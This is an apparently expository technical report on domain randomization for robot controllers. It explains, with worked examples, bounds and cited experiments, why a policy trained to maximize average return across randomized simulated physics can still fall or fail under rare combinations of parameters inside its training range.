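# Catastrophic Failures under Rare Physics in Robot Policies Trained for Average Return

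## Training one controller on many simulated physics

In domain randomization, engineers train a single robot controller on many simulators that differ in their masses, frictions, motor gains and delays, rather than on one simulator that matches the real robot as closely as possible. They tune the controller to do well on average across all the simulators. Researchers have used the method on walking robots, humanoids, drones and robot arms. However, a controller with an excellent average can still fall over, drop an object or lose control under a few improbable combinations of physical constants, and those combinations can lie well inside the range it trained on.

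### Policies, episodes and returns

The controller is a *policy*, a learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses (joint angles, speeds, sometimes the position of an object) to what its motors do next. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. Each attempt is an *episode*, which runs from a starting pose until a time limit or an early end. At each step, a formula written by the engineers gives a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this makes no essential difference here.

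The reward formula determines how much a failure lowers the return. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated hopper whose reward at each step was its forward speed, minus a small penalty for motor effort, plus a bonus of 1 for staying up. The episode stopped when the torso sank too low or pitched too far, so a hopper that fell lost only the rewards from the rest of the 1,000 possible steps. A return above 2,500 meant, roughly, that the hopper had kept going to the end. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push a puck, with a reward of 0 at each step when the puck was close enough to its target and −1 at every other step. Their training episodes last 100 steps, so a return lies between −100 and 0.

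A few bodies recur in the experiments. The hopper is a two-dimensional figure with one leg and three motorized joints, and it has to hop forward as fast as it can. The half-cheetah, also two-dimensional, runs on two legs with six motorized joints. The ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The humanoid has two legs, two arms and a torso, and the name covers both a benchmark figure and simulated copies of real robots. The pushing arm is a seven-joint robot arm that slides a puck across a table.

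### Why the training happens in simulation

Peng and colleagues needed about 100 million control steps to train each policy by trial and error, which took eight hours in simulation on a cluster of 100 processor cores. At the arm's nominal 0.04 seconds per step, one real arm would have needed more than 46 days of uninterrupted pushing. An untrained policy also moves more or less at random, which can damage the robot and is dangerous for anyone nearby. Simulators have since become much faster, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes some that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

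*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) attributes the reality gap, the mismatch between simulator and world, to physical phenomena that the simulator omits, wrong values for the parameters it includes, and the division of continuous motion into discrete steps. A policy trained in a single simulator fits that simulator's mistakes along with its physics. Domain randomization mainly addresses the wrong parameter values. Nobody knows the exact friction of the real floor, for example, so the policy trains on many frictions.

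The idea is older than deep learning. According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995, and two years later Jakobi conjectured that even a crude simulation would be enough if the controllers evolved to be "reliably fit" in it. The standard modern objective is only average return, which is a weaker requirement than reliable fitness.

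### Domain randomization, step by step

Write ξ for the list of physical constants that vary, the *dynamics parameters*. Before training, the engineers choose a range for each constant and a probability distribution p(ξ) over the ranges. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a value of ξ from p(ξ) and set up the simulator with it.
2. Run the current policy for one episode, holding ξ fixed, and record what happened.
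3. Adjust the weights of the network so as to raise the return on recorded episodes.
4. Draw a new ξ and start again.

In Peng and colleagues' work, ξ had 95 entries. They varied the mass of each arm link from 0.25 to 4 times its default, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the friction of the puck from 0.1 to 5. Ranges for humanoids tend to be narrower. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) varies static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, shifts the robot's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres to either side, and adds some mass to the hands. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) uses the same friction range for humanoid walking and also varies joint stiffness from 80 to 500.

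The policy usually does not receive ξ as an input, since values such as friction coefficients are not available on a real robot. A network with memory can still infer something about ξ from how the body has responded so far in the episode, and Peng and colleagues used one for that reason. A network with neither memory nor past steps among its inputs must respond to the same reading in the same way whatever the physics.

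Projects differ in how often they redraw the physical parameters. Muratore and colleagues say that drawing once per episode is the most common approach but lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes software for training policies in the Gazebo simulator, redraws every ten episodes in its example. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* and *Ada-BFM* (2026), another humanoid project, draw the parameters only once, at the start. With a single draw, the policy trains only on the combinations that the simulated copies of the robot received.

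Randomization does raise the average score. *GzDRL* tested it on balancing a pendulum on a flying quadrotor, with masses, inertias and motor response times up to 10 percent above or below nominal. Over 1,000 episodes with random physics, a policy trained on fixed physics averaged 440 and one trained on varied physics averaged 643. The spread around the average also widened, from 176 to 232, and these figures don't show whether the poor episodes were scattered across the range of physics or concentrated in one part of it.

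### Three ways to score a policy

Let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π under physics ξ. (It is an expectation because starting positions and noise differ from episode to episode even when ξ does not.) Standard domain randomization maximizes the *expected-return objective*:

J_mean(π) = E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ] = ∫ J(π, ξ) p(ξ) dξ

Muratore and colleagues define the method by this formula. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) states the same objective for controllers that damp vibration in car drivetrains. The formula weights each physics by its probability and does not measure how the returns are spread around their mean.

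Robust control, an older branch of control theory, looks instead at the *worst-case return*:

J_worst(π) = min_{ξ∈Ξ} J(π, ξ)

Here Ξ is the whole parameter range. The score doesn't depend on how likely each condition is, so one that occurs once in a billion draws can determine it. Nobody can test every point of a continuous range, so in practice the score is the lowest return among the values tested.

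Rajeswaran and colleagues took a middle course, the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases:

CVaR_ε(π) = (1/ε) ∫ J(π, ξ) p(ξ) dξ, taken over those ξ with J(π, ξ) ≤ y_ε

The threshold y_ε is the return that a fraction ε of the draws do not exceed, and CVaR is the average of the returns at or below it. When ε = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as ε shrinks toward zero, it approaches the worst case.

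Suppose a policy returns 3,000 under 99 percent of draws and 100 under the remaining 1 percent, where it falls almost at once. Its mean return is 2,971 and its worst-case return is 100. Its CVaR is also 100 at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.1, the level that Rajeswaran and colleagues mostly used, it is 2,710, because nine tenths of the worst tenth are episodes that return 3,000. A failure much rarer than ε barely lowers CVaR, just as it barely lowers the mean.

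### Rare regimes and catastrophic failures

A *rare regime* is a region of dynamics parameters inside the training range that has low probability under the training distribution. There is no agreed cut-off for "low", so the term covers regimes drawn once in a hundred samples as well as those drawn once in a million, which are far harder to find.

Rarity in this sense depends on the distribution the engineers chose. For a wheeled robot, *Actuator Reality Shaping* multiplies the joint stiffness by a factor between 0.3 and 3.0, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. A joint has less than half its nominal stiffness in about 22 percent of these draws, but the figure would be about 7 percent if the draws were uniform on a linear scale over the same range. The frequency in the real world may differ from both. A real robot also does not redraw its physics before each attempt. If its constants happen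 to lie in a one-in-a-thousand regime where the policy falls, it will fall on nearly every attempt until somebody repairs it or retrains the policy.

A *catastrophic failure* is a fall, a dropped object or a loss of control that defeats the task. A humanoid that walks a tenth slower on a slick floor has lost some return but has not failed in this sense. Return does not always distinguish such a loss from a catastrophic failure. With the hopper's reward, a return of 1,500 could come from a slow hop that lasted all 1,000 steps or a fast one that ended in a fall halfway.

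### Inside the range, outside it, and outside the simulator

People often say that a robot failed because "the physics was different", which can describe three situations. Suppose a humanoid trained with friction between 0.3 and 1.6.

The robot may fall when friction is 0.35 and its centre of mass sits far to one side. Both values are in the training range, and the training distribution gives some probability to combinations near this one. The rest of this report is about such failures in rare regimes.

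The controller may fall on ice, with friction at 0.1, because its training never included such a floor. Some researchers test for such failures. *HORIZON* (2026), for example, reports success under a stress test in which every physical shift exceeds nominal real-world operating ranges.

A robot may also fall because its battery voltage sags under load and the motors deliver less torque than the policy commanded. Aljalbout and colleagues list battery behaviour, bending links, heat and wear among the effects that simulators commonly leave out. A simulator that doesn't model the battery has no battery parameters to vary, so the effect can't be added to training that way.

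A policy that fails under physics outside its training range needs a wider range, and one that fails because the simulator omits an effect needs a better simulator. Neither change helps if the failing condition was already in the range. Widening the range may even hurt, since Yonezawa and colleagues note that wide randomization makes learning harder and the resulting policies more cautious.

The literature uses these terms loosely. Rajeswaran and colleagues use "unmodeled effects" to describe a test in which they vary the torso mass after holding it fixed in training. Their simulator does model mass, so by the division above this is physics outside the training range.

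### Rare combinations of ordinary values

A ξ can be improbable even if none of its values is unusual. With the humanoid ranges in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model*, friction falls in its lowest fifth, between 0.30 and 0.56, in one draw out of five. The same odds apply to a centre of mass 3 to 5 centimetres to the left, a centre of mass 3 to 5 centimetres too high, and hands that carry more than four fifths of the largest extra mass. If the draws are independent, all four occur together only once in 625 draws, yet a slippery floor is plausibly worst for a body that is top-heavy, lopsided and loaded.

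The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The pushing arm's 100 million training steps amount to about a million episodes, each with its own draw of ξ. Dividing the range of each of the 95 parameters into just two halves already gives about 4 × 10^28 combinations. This figure overstates the problem, since most of those parameters surely do not interact in any way that matters, but nobody knows beforehand which few do.

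Yonezawa and colleagues tested their drivetrain controllers on 100 random draws and on all 256 corners of the range, which are the combinations of the minimum and maximum of six physical parameters and two target levels. For policies trained with domain randomization alone, the tracking error averaged 0.95 over the random draws. At one corner, reported separately, it was 2.60 and varied a great deal between training runs. Part of that increase comes from the corner itself, because the error with no controller also rose, from 2.03 to 6.40. A shaking drivetrain is also a different kind of failure from a robot falling. Still, if the eight quantities vary uniformly and independently, the chance that a draw falls within the tenth of every range nearest a given corner is one in a hundred million, so 100 random draws will almost certainly miss that region.

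Some of these combinations are rightly rare, because no real robot has them. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that implausible or inconsistent combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons, and recommends ranges that respect the dependencies between parameters. But drawing parameters independently can also make realistic combinations too rare. Wear can make an old robot's joint both looser and rougher, but a simulator that draws the two changes separately will rarely produce them together.

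The usual argument for domain randomization is coverage. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as training on a distribution broad enough to include the real world. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that if the training range covers the true dynamics, the policy will be able to perform there. The expected-return objective doesn't guarantee this. It includes the return J(π, ξ) under each covered condition ξ with weight p(ξ), but sets no minimum for that return. A policy can therefore be excellent on average and still useless under some conditions in its own training distribution.

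## Why the best average can include a complete failure

Even if training finds the policy with the highest possible mean return, that policy may still fall every time in some rare regime, mostly because a rare regime contributes little to the mean.

### How much a high average leaves open

Let J*(ξ) be the best return that any policy can reach under physics ξ. The shortfall of a policy π under that physics is

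g(ξ) = J*(ξ) − J(π, ξ)

and it is never negative. Suppose that the shortfall, averaged over the training distribution, is at most Δ. Take any region A of the parameter range, with probability p. The average splits into a part from inside A and a part from outside:

p · E[g | inside A] + (1 − p) · E[g | outside A] ≤ Δ

The outside part can't be negative, so the inside part alone is also at most Δ. Dividing by p gives

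E[g | inside A] ≤ Δ / p

No smaller limit holds in general, because a policy whose entire shortfall lies inside A has a mean shortfall there of exactly Δ/p. Suppose the best achievable return is 3,500 under every physics and a policy averages 3,430, so Δ = 70. In a region with p = 0.02, the mean shortfall can be 70 / 0.02 = 3,500, the entire achievable return. A policy with 98 percent of the maximum score may therefore earn nothing in one draw out of fifty. It could also have the same average by losing a harmless 70 under every physics.

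Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove essentially the same bound and build a theory of domain randomization on it. They consider M possible simulators, each with probability 1/M. If some policy comes within C of the best return in every simulator, then the policy with the best average comes within M × C in every simulator. With M = 1,000 and C = 10, that guarantee allows a shortfall of 10,000, so when the top return is 3,500, even a return of zero satisfies it. Maximizing the average can actually lead to such a failure. A policy that loses 10 in every simulator has a mean shortfall of 10, while one that is perfect in 999 simulators and earns nothing in the last has a mean shortfall of only 3.5. Maximizing the mean selects the second policy, although the first is nearly perfect everywhere.

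### Two gaits on slippery ground

The bound limits how badly a policy can perform in a rare regime, but it doesn't explain why training would produce a policy that performs that badly. In an invented example that shows one reason, a walking robot meets good grip with probability 0.98 and slippery ground with probability 0.02, and it can use one of two gaits.

| | Fast gait | Cautious gait |
|---|---|---|
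| Return on good grip | 3,500 | 3,300 |
| Return on slippery ground | 300 | 3,000 |
| Mean return | 3,436 | 3,294 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.1 | 2,860 | 3,240 |
| Worst-case return | 300 | 3,000 |

The fast gait falls early on slippery ground, yet its mean return is 142 higher than the cautious gait's. The cautious gait's return is 200 lower on good grip and 2,700 higher on slippery ground. If p is the probability of slippery ground, the cautious gait has the higher mean only when 2,700p exceeds 200(1 − p), or when p is above about 6.9 percent.

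Ranking the gaits by CVaR instead of average return can reverse the choice. For ε of at least 0.02, the fast gait has a CVaR of 3,500 − 64/ε and the cautious gait has one of 3,300 − 6/ε. The two are equal at ε = 0.29, and the cautious gait has the higher CVaR when ε is smaller.

The fast gait's fall is a *trade-off failure*: the best policy for the average includes it because avoiding it would cost more elsewhere. More training does not remove such a failure. If anything, a better optimizer will find the fast gait more reliably. (A learning failure, where training misses a policy that is better even on the average, is a different problem and needs a different remedy.)

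Caution reduces average return by about this much in real training runs too. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained one hopper for average return and another on the worst tenth of episodes. On a grid of test conditions, the first averaged 3,224 and the second averaged 3,063, or 5 percent less. In the invented example, the cautious gait scores just under 6 percent less on good grip.

### What a fall costs

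The average reflects how much worse a fall is than a slow walk only to the extent that the reward formula penalizes the fall, and the penalty has to be very large to change which gait has the better mean. In the example, the fast gait would have to score below −6,800 on slippery ground before the cautious gait came out ahead. That threshold would be −16,800 if slippery ground had a probability of 0.01, and −196,800 if the probability were 0.001.

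Common reward formulas come nowhere near such values. Written out, the hopper's reward at each step is

r(s, a) = v_x − 0.001‖a‖² + b

where v_x is the forward velocity, a is the list of motor commands and b = 1 is the bonus for staying up. The formula has no term for falling. The half-cheetah's reward has the same form, with a weight of 0.1 on effort, and its episode ends when the head drops too low. The return of an early fall is therefore close to zero, whether a real robot would have toppled gently or broken a leg. Setting the fast gait's return on slippery ground to zero, instead of 300, only moves the break-even probability from 6.9 to 6.25 percent.

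Peng and colleagues' pushing task limits the effect of a failure on the average return in another way, by giving the same penalty of 1 per step whether the puck stops just short of the target or flies off the table.

Engineers can add a penalty for falling. In the two-gait example, the penalty would have to exceed 7,100, about twice the return of a perfect episode, and choosing it would require knowing how rare the slippery ground is and how much return the cautious gait gives up. A penalty that large also changes which behavior scores best early in training, when the policy still falls often. With the hopper's bonus, a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would collect 1,000. If a good run scores 3,500 and a fall scores 300 − 7,100, hopping beats standing only once the robot falls in fewer than about 24 percent of episodes. A half-trained hopper falls more often than that, so it could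 improve its score by standing still.

In some control problems, even rare failures dominate the average. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The cost is the long-run average of the squared state and the squared control effort. If a controller fails to stabilize the system, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the average cost is therefore infinite if the controller fails on any set of systems with nonzero probability. Minimizing the average thus requires stabilizing practically every system in the sampling region. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that lowers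 the average cost at each iteration while keeping the systems stable. These results don't carry over to the hopper, because the episode ends when it falls and an unstable gait can therefore lose only a finite amount of reward.

### When a policy can identify the physics

So far the robot has had to choose one gait for the whole episode. A policy with memory could do better by testing the ground and then switching. Suppose each gait earns its return evenly over 1,000 steps, and 50 steps of cautious walking reveal the grip. A policy that starts with those 50 steps and then picks the right gait earns 3,490 on good grip and 3,000 on slippery ground. Its mean of 3,480 is higher than that of either fixed gait, so maximizing the average now favours a policy that stays upright on both surfaces.

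However, each cautious step on good grip lowers the return by 0.2, so when slippery ground has probability 0.02, the test is worth making only if it takes at most 275 steps. At probability 0.001, the limit is 13 steps. Below some probability, even the best policy with memory will skip the test and fall when the ground is slippery. The trade-off disappears at every probability only if the robot can detect slippery ground without losing any return, for example if the fast gait begins to slip noticeably while the robot can still slow down safely.

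Chen and colleagues give a general analysis of when memory helps. They assume that domain randomization searches policies that can use the entire history of the episode and finds the one with the highest average return over M equally likely simulators. The real robot matches one of the simulators, but the policy is not given that simulator's identity. The "sim-to-real gap" is the shortfall g in that simulator, which in their setting is at most H, the number of steps in an episode.

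Their strongest result needs two conditions. The first is that the robot can recover from anything: from every state, some way of acting reaches any other state within D steps on average. The other is that the simulators are distinguishable. For every pair there must be some state and action after which their probabilities for the next state differ by at least δ in total. The gap in every simulator is then at most of order

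D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

where S is the number of states. The bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, so in a long enough episode the loss per step becomes negligible.

The proof constructs a policy that identifies the physics by elimination. The policy takes two candidate simulators, goes to the state where some action makes them differ most, tries that action many times and discards the candidate that fits the outcomes less well. It repeats this until one candidate remains, then acts optimally for that candidate. The best-average policy may behave differently, but its average must be at least as high. Its gap in any one simulator is therefore at most M times the elimination policy's bound, by the same reasoning as Δ/p. This step contributes one of the three factors of M in the formula.

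If some simulators are too similar to tell apart, the bound grows to order D√(M³H log(MH)), which is informative only for small sets of simulators. Even with D, the logarithm and the hidden constant all set to 1, the bound is below H only when M³ is smaller than H. For H = 1,000 steps, that means fewer than ten simulators. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, also criticize such guarantees for scaling badly with the number of candidates.

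For continuous parameters like friction, Chen and colleagues replace 1/M with the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one, and the bound divides by that probability. The bound also requires the policy's return to change smoothly between neighbouring simulators. A gait that works at a friction of 0.31 and fails at 0.30 meets this requirement only with a very large smoothness constant, which weakens the bound further.

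The recovery condition is the hardest to reconcile with falling robots. In the hopper task, a fall ends the episode, so no action can lead back from it. Chen and colleagues give a small example of what can happen without the condition. A starting state offers M actions. In simulator i, only action i leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and every other action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. The policy must choose before it has learned anything, so it chooses wrongly with probability 1 − 1/M and loses nearly the whole return. No single policy succeeds in all the simulators, although each is easy on its own. A robot that falls on its first fast step on a slick floor is in much the same position.

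Memory can fail to help even where every mistake is reversible. In another construction by Chen and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step in every simulator. A second action gives less than 1/4 in all simulators but one, where it gives 1. With 1,000 steps, the construction has 4,005 simulators. Trying the second action once loses more than 1/4 in each of 4,004 simulators, or more than 1,001 in total, and can gain at most 500 in the remaining one. The best-average policy therefore never tries it and gets only half the possible reward in that one simulator, even though a single try might have been enough to identify it.

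These constructions are deliberately extreme, and the theory does not show how often real robots resemble them. But *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023), which studies policies that adapt to each new task from experience, reports that standard methods maximize the average over tasks and often do poorly on the difficult ones. That alone doesn't establish a trade-off, since imperfect learning could produce the same pattern.

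### Regimes where no policy could succeed

Some failures happen whatever the policy does. If the two-gait example also included a sheet of ice on which every gait falls and returns 100, the worst-case return would be 100 for both gaits and would no longer be a reason to prefer the cautious one. Greenberg and colleagues likewise criticize maximizing the minimum return because this objective may give no meaningful result when the worst outcome is unavoidable.

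A better comparison uses the shortfall g(ξ), which the literature calls *regret*. On the ice both gaits have a regret of zero, because no better return was available. If the better gait's return on each surface is taken as the best achievable, the fast gait's largest regret is 2,700, on slippery ground, and the cautious gait's is 200, on good grip. Fujinami and colleagues define their version of robust control by the worst shortfall rather than the worst cost, and note that this is nonstandard.

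Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a setting of the environment *feasible* if some policy can reach an expected return of at least a threshold λ under it. They look for the policy whose lowest expected return across the feasible settings is as high as possible. Choosing a policy by regret can lead to a different policy, because a drop from 3,500 to 3,000 in an easy regime counts for more regret than a drop from 800 to 500 in a hard one, although the second leaves the robot with a much lower return.

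Infeasible regimes can also make a policy fail in feasible ones. Lanier and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent searches for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. Each step without reaching the goal carries a penalty of 1, up to 20 steps, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15. Most of the possible goal positions lie in the lava, where no policy can reach the required return of −10. An agent trained on the average over all positions learned to jump into the lava immediately. An unsuccessful search has a return of −20 and a jump has a return of −15, so jumping gives the better average even though the agent then never reaches the goals on the platform. If a successful search took ten steps, jumping would have the better average whenever more than half of the goals were in the lava. The same could happen to a walking robot if falling quickly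 scored better than continuing to try to walk under physics that make every gait fail.

Distinguishing an infeasible regime from a trade-off failure requires estimating J*(ξ), which takes a lot of computation. Lanier and colleagues varied the random forces that push the torso in three simulated bodies, including the hopper and the half-cheetah. For each body, they trained seven policies specifically for each setting in an 11-by-11 grid, a total of 847 training runs. These estimates can still be too low, because a successful policy may exist even if all seven runs fail.

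A large regret also does not prove that a better all-round policy exists. J*(ξ) is the return of a policy made for one physics, while a real policy must work without being told which physics it faces. In Chen and colleagues' example with the M starting actions, every simulator is feasible, yet every policy has a large regret in most of them. Showing that a failure is a trade-off requires a single policy, with the same sensors and memory, that avoids that failure but has a lower mean return overall.

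### The case for maximizing the average

The fast gait may still be the right choice. If 980 of 1,000 robots walk on good grip and 20 on slippery ground, the fast gait earns 142,000 more return in total, but 20 robots fall. The cautious gait therefore gives up 7,100 of return for each fall avoided. If the returns already include repairs, delays and the danger to bystanders, the cautious gait is the worse choice, and an owner who repeatedly makes that trade ends up worse off. Maximizing the mean is correct if the training distribution matches the conditions of use and the return accounts for every harm.

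Fujinami and colleagues defend averaging on more technical grounds. They gather data from experiments on the real linear system, then draw the training systems uniformly from a confidence region around the estimated parameters. As the data grow, the excess cost of the controller with the best average shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. Their bound for robust control shrinks more slowly by a factor that depends on the system, though they haven't proved that this gap is unavoidable. Robust control does better when data are scarce. Their setting is unusually favourable to averaging because the data determine the training distribution and instability makes the cost infinite.

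In robotics, engineers often set the distribution by choosing broad ranges that look reasonable. Fickinger and colleagues study fitting it to recorded data from the real system instead. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true physics as the data accumulate, under assumptions that include that only one set of parameters can reproduce the data. A robot that operates in a one-in-a-thousand regime would then train mostly in that regime, and its falls there would dominate the average.

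Better data about the physics cannot correct a return that leaves out some of the losses a failure causes, however. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a product that works badly for a tenth of its customers and so deters other people from buying it. No individual customer's return includes those lost sales. Lanier and colleagues accept average-case training where its results are known to carry over to actual use, or where somebody can check that they do. They call it unacceptable in many cases where safety or regulation requires good performance under conditions that count little toward the average and nobody can test the policy sufficiently beforehand.

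## Why learning neglects physics it rarely samples

The robot with two gaits fell on slippery ground because the fast gait had the higher mean return. Suppose a third gait earns 3,500 on good grip, like the fast gait, and 3,000 on slippery ground, like the cautious one. Its mean return is 3,490, higher than that of either other gait. If training still produces the fast gait, the falls are a learning failure.

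### How often training meets a rare combination

Suppose a robot falls only when three independent parameters, such as friction, joint damping and torso mass, are each in the lowest tenth of their distributions. This combination has probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran 240 simulators per update, each with its own draw of the parameters, and made 200 updates. About 79 percent of updates (0.999²⁴⁰) would contain no example of the combination, and the run's 48,000 episodes would contain about 48. Each further parameter that must also be in its lowest tenth for the robot to fall divides that number by ten.

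| Parameters that must be in their lowest tenth | Probability | Updates with no example | Expected examples in 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 9% | 480 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 48 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 97.6% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.48 |

With five parameters, about 62 percent of training runs would finish without a single example.

The hopper's actual distributions make extreme values even rarer. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran, 2019) describes them as bell curves cut off at both ends. Torso mass ranges from 3 to 9, but only 3.4 percent of draws fall in the lowest tenth of that range. About two of the 48,000 episodes have mass, friction and joint inertia all in the lowest tenth of their ranges. If joint damping must be low as well, the expected number of episodes is 0.1.

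Even with these counts, the robot may not fall, because a network can apply what it learned under similar physics. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper on its worst episodes with the torso mass fixed at 6. It still coped with a broad range of other masses, though the range was narrower than when mass varied during training. A rare combination is most dangerous when it requires behaviour that more common physics doesn't reward.

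### How much a rare regime counts in each update

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by estimating which small change to the network's weights would raise the return fastest. That direction is the gradient. Divide the parameter range into regimes, write pᵢ for the probability of regime i and Jᵢ(w) for the expected return there when the network has weights w. Because the mean return is a weighted sum, so is its gradient:

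∇J_mean(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇Jᵢ(w)

Each regime contributes its gradient, weighted by its probability, to the update. If the rare regime has probability 0.001 and both regimes have gradients of the same magnitude, the rare regime contributes 999 times less than the common one. This ratio follows from the objective alone, so running more simulators does not change it.

The weighting is correct for maximizing the mean. If improving the common regime neither helps nor harms the rare one, each small training step improves the rare regime a thousandth as much as it would if the robot trained only there. Training may end long before these improvements produce a new gait.

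A regime's own gradient can also be close to zero. If the robot falls at the same moment on slippery ground no matter what small change training makes to its gait, no such change scores better than another. Making slippery ground ten times as likely would still leave almost no gradient to follow. To reach the third gait, the robot might have to pass through clumsy intermediate gaits that score worse on both surfaces, and gradient methods tend to stop at such a barrier.

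### A few noisy episodes

Training estimates the gradient from the episodes in the current batch. With 240 episodes and a regime of probability 0.001, most batches give the regime no weight. A batch with one example gives it a weight of 1/240, about four times its true probability. The errors cancel over many updates, but a single update can be far off.

Episodes from common physics also add noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose single-episode estimates have standard deviation σ along the direction that would help in the rare regime, and the rare regime's own gradient has length g. The average of N episodes then has standard deviation σ/√N along that direction, while the rare regime contributes pg. Even under the optimistic assumption that σ = g, with p = 0.001 and 240 episodes the noise is about 65 times the contribution. The two are equal when N = 1/p², which is a million episodes per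 update.

Rajeswaran and colleagues used trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which rescales each update to keep the change in the policy within a set limit, so even a weak gradient can produce a full-sized step. But once the policy has little left to gain in the common regimes, noise largely determines the step's direction.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) proves a related result for training on CVaR, the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes. An algorithm that collects ordinary episodes and learns only from that fraction loses a factor of 1/α in sample efficiency. Drawing episodes directly from the worst fraction would cut the variance of its gradient estimate to at most α times the original, provided that the algorithm locates the cut-off accurately. For α = 0.01, that is at least a hundredfold reduction. The theorem does not cover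 training on mean return, but it quantifies how inefficient it is to wait for rare cases to turn up by chance.

An experiment in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) helps separate the effect of missing data from that of small weights. In a modified half-cheetah task, 98 percent of episodes rewarded running at a speed of 2, and the other 2 percent rewarded a speed of 4 and carried a large bonus. The policy did not receive the target speed as an input. With ordinary random sampling, the cheetah ran at close to 2 nearly all the time, and the mean return had a median of 1,071 across ten training runs.

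They also trained policies with the weighted sum above, gathering episodes from both cases for every update and weighting them 0.98 and 0.02. The median rose to 2,796, so random sampling had lowered it considerably. However, a method that changed how often the rare case occurred during training reached 5,464, measured under the original probabilities. So even when every update included the rare case with exactly the right weight, training still produced a policy with about half the attainable mean.

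The rare event in this experiment changes the target and the reward but not the physics, and it is a chance to earn a bonus, whereas rare physics usually creates a risk of falling. The experiment demonstrates the learning problem but doesn't show how often that problem makes robots fall.

### Value estimates that fit common physics

Most of these algorithms train a *value estimator* alongside the policy, which predicts the return still to come from the robot's current situation. The algorithm compares the outcome of an action with this prediction, then makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse.

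*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* describes the estimator that results from domain randomization as an approximate average over the physics:

Q̄(s, a) ≈ E_ξ[ Q(s, a; ξ) ]

where Q(s, a; ξ) is the value of taking action a in state s under physics ξ. At the start of an episode, when nothing yet distinguishes slippery ground from good grip, this is about right. The fast gait in the two-gait example has a predicted return of 3,436. If the robot tries something on slippery ground that raises its return from 300 to 600, the outcome is still 2,836 below the prediction, so the update makes the helpful actions less likely. It penalizes them less than the actions that earned 300, and over many slippery episodes this difference favours the better actions. With one slippery episode in a batch, there may be nothing to compare it with.

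The formula overstates the estimator's error later in the episode. Once the robot is sliding, the best prediction averages only over physics that would make it slide, and a network can learn that prediction from enough examples. But those examples are scarce because falls end episodes early. If the robot falls after 50 of 1,000 steps, the 48 rare episodes supply 2,400 of about 48 million steps, or 0.005 percent of the estimator's training data.

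How much harm a wrong prediction of return does depends on the algorithm. If the update uses the complete return of each episode, subtracting the same wrong prediction from every outcome in a given state adds noise but does not change the average gradient. Many algorithms, however, use the rewards from only part of an episode and rely on the estimator's prediction for the rest. If the estimator overrates a state from which the robot is about to fall, its error then biases the gradient, and more data of the same kind may not remove that bias.

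Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their hopper learned much better with a value estimator than without one, but they did not measure the estimator's error separately in rare physics. The idea that such errors cause falls there is therefore still a conjecture. These errors also can't fully explain learning failures, because Paul and colleagues gave their estimator the rare event as an input, and ordinary training still failed to account for the event.

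### When common physics undoes what the robot learned

One network controls the robot under every physics, so a change that helps in one regime can hurt in another. Write g_R for the gradient in the rare regime and g_C for the gradient everywhere else. A small step of size η along the mean gradient changes the return in the rare regime by approximately

η [ p‖g_R‖² + (1 − p) g_R · g_C ]

The term g_R · g_C is negative when following one regime's gradient lowers return in the other. With p = 0.001 and gradients of equal length, the rare return falls if the angle between them exceeds 90.06 degrees, so almost any conflict is enough to lower it. The mean return still rises, so the training curve would not show the loss.

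Such a loss need not be permanent. As the common regimes approach their best return, g_C shrinks, and exact gradient steps would eventually improve the rare regime again if they could reach a better policy for both. With noisy steps and a limited budget, training may end before this happens.

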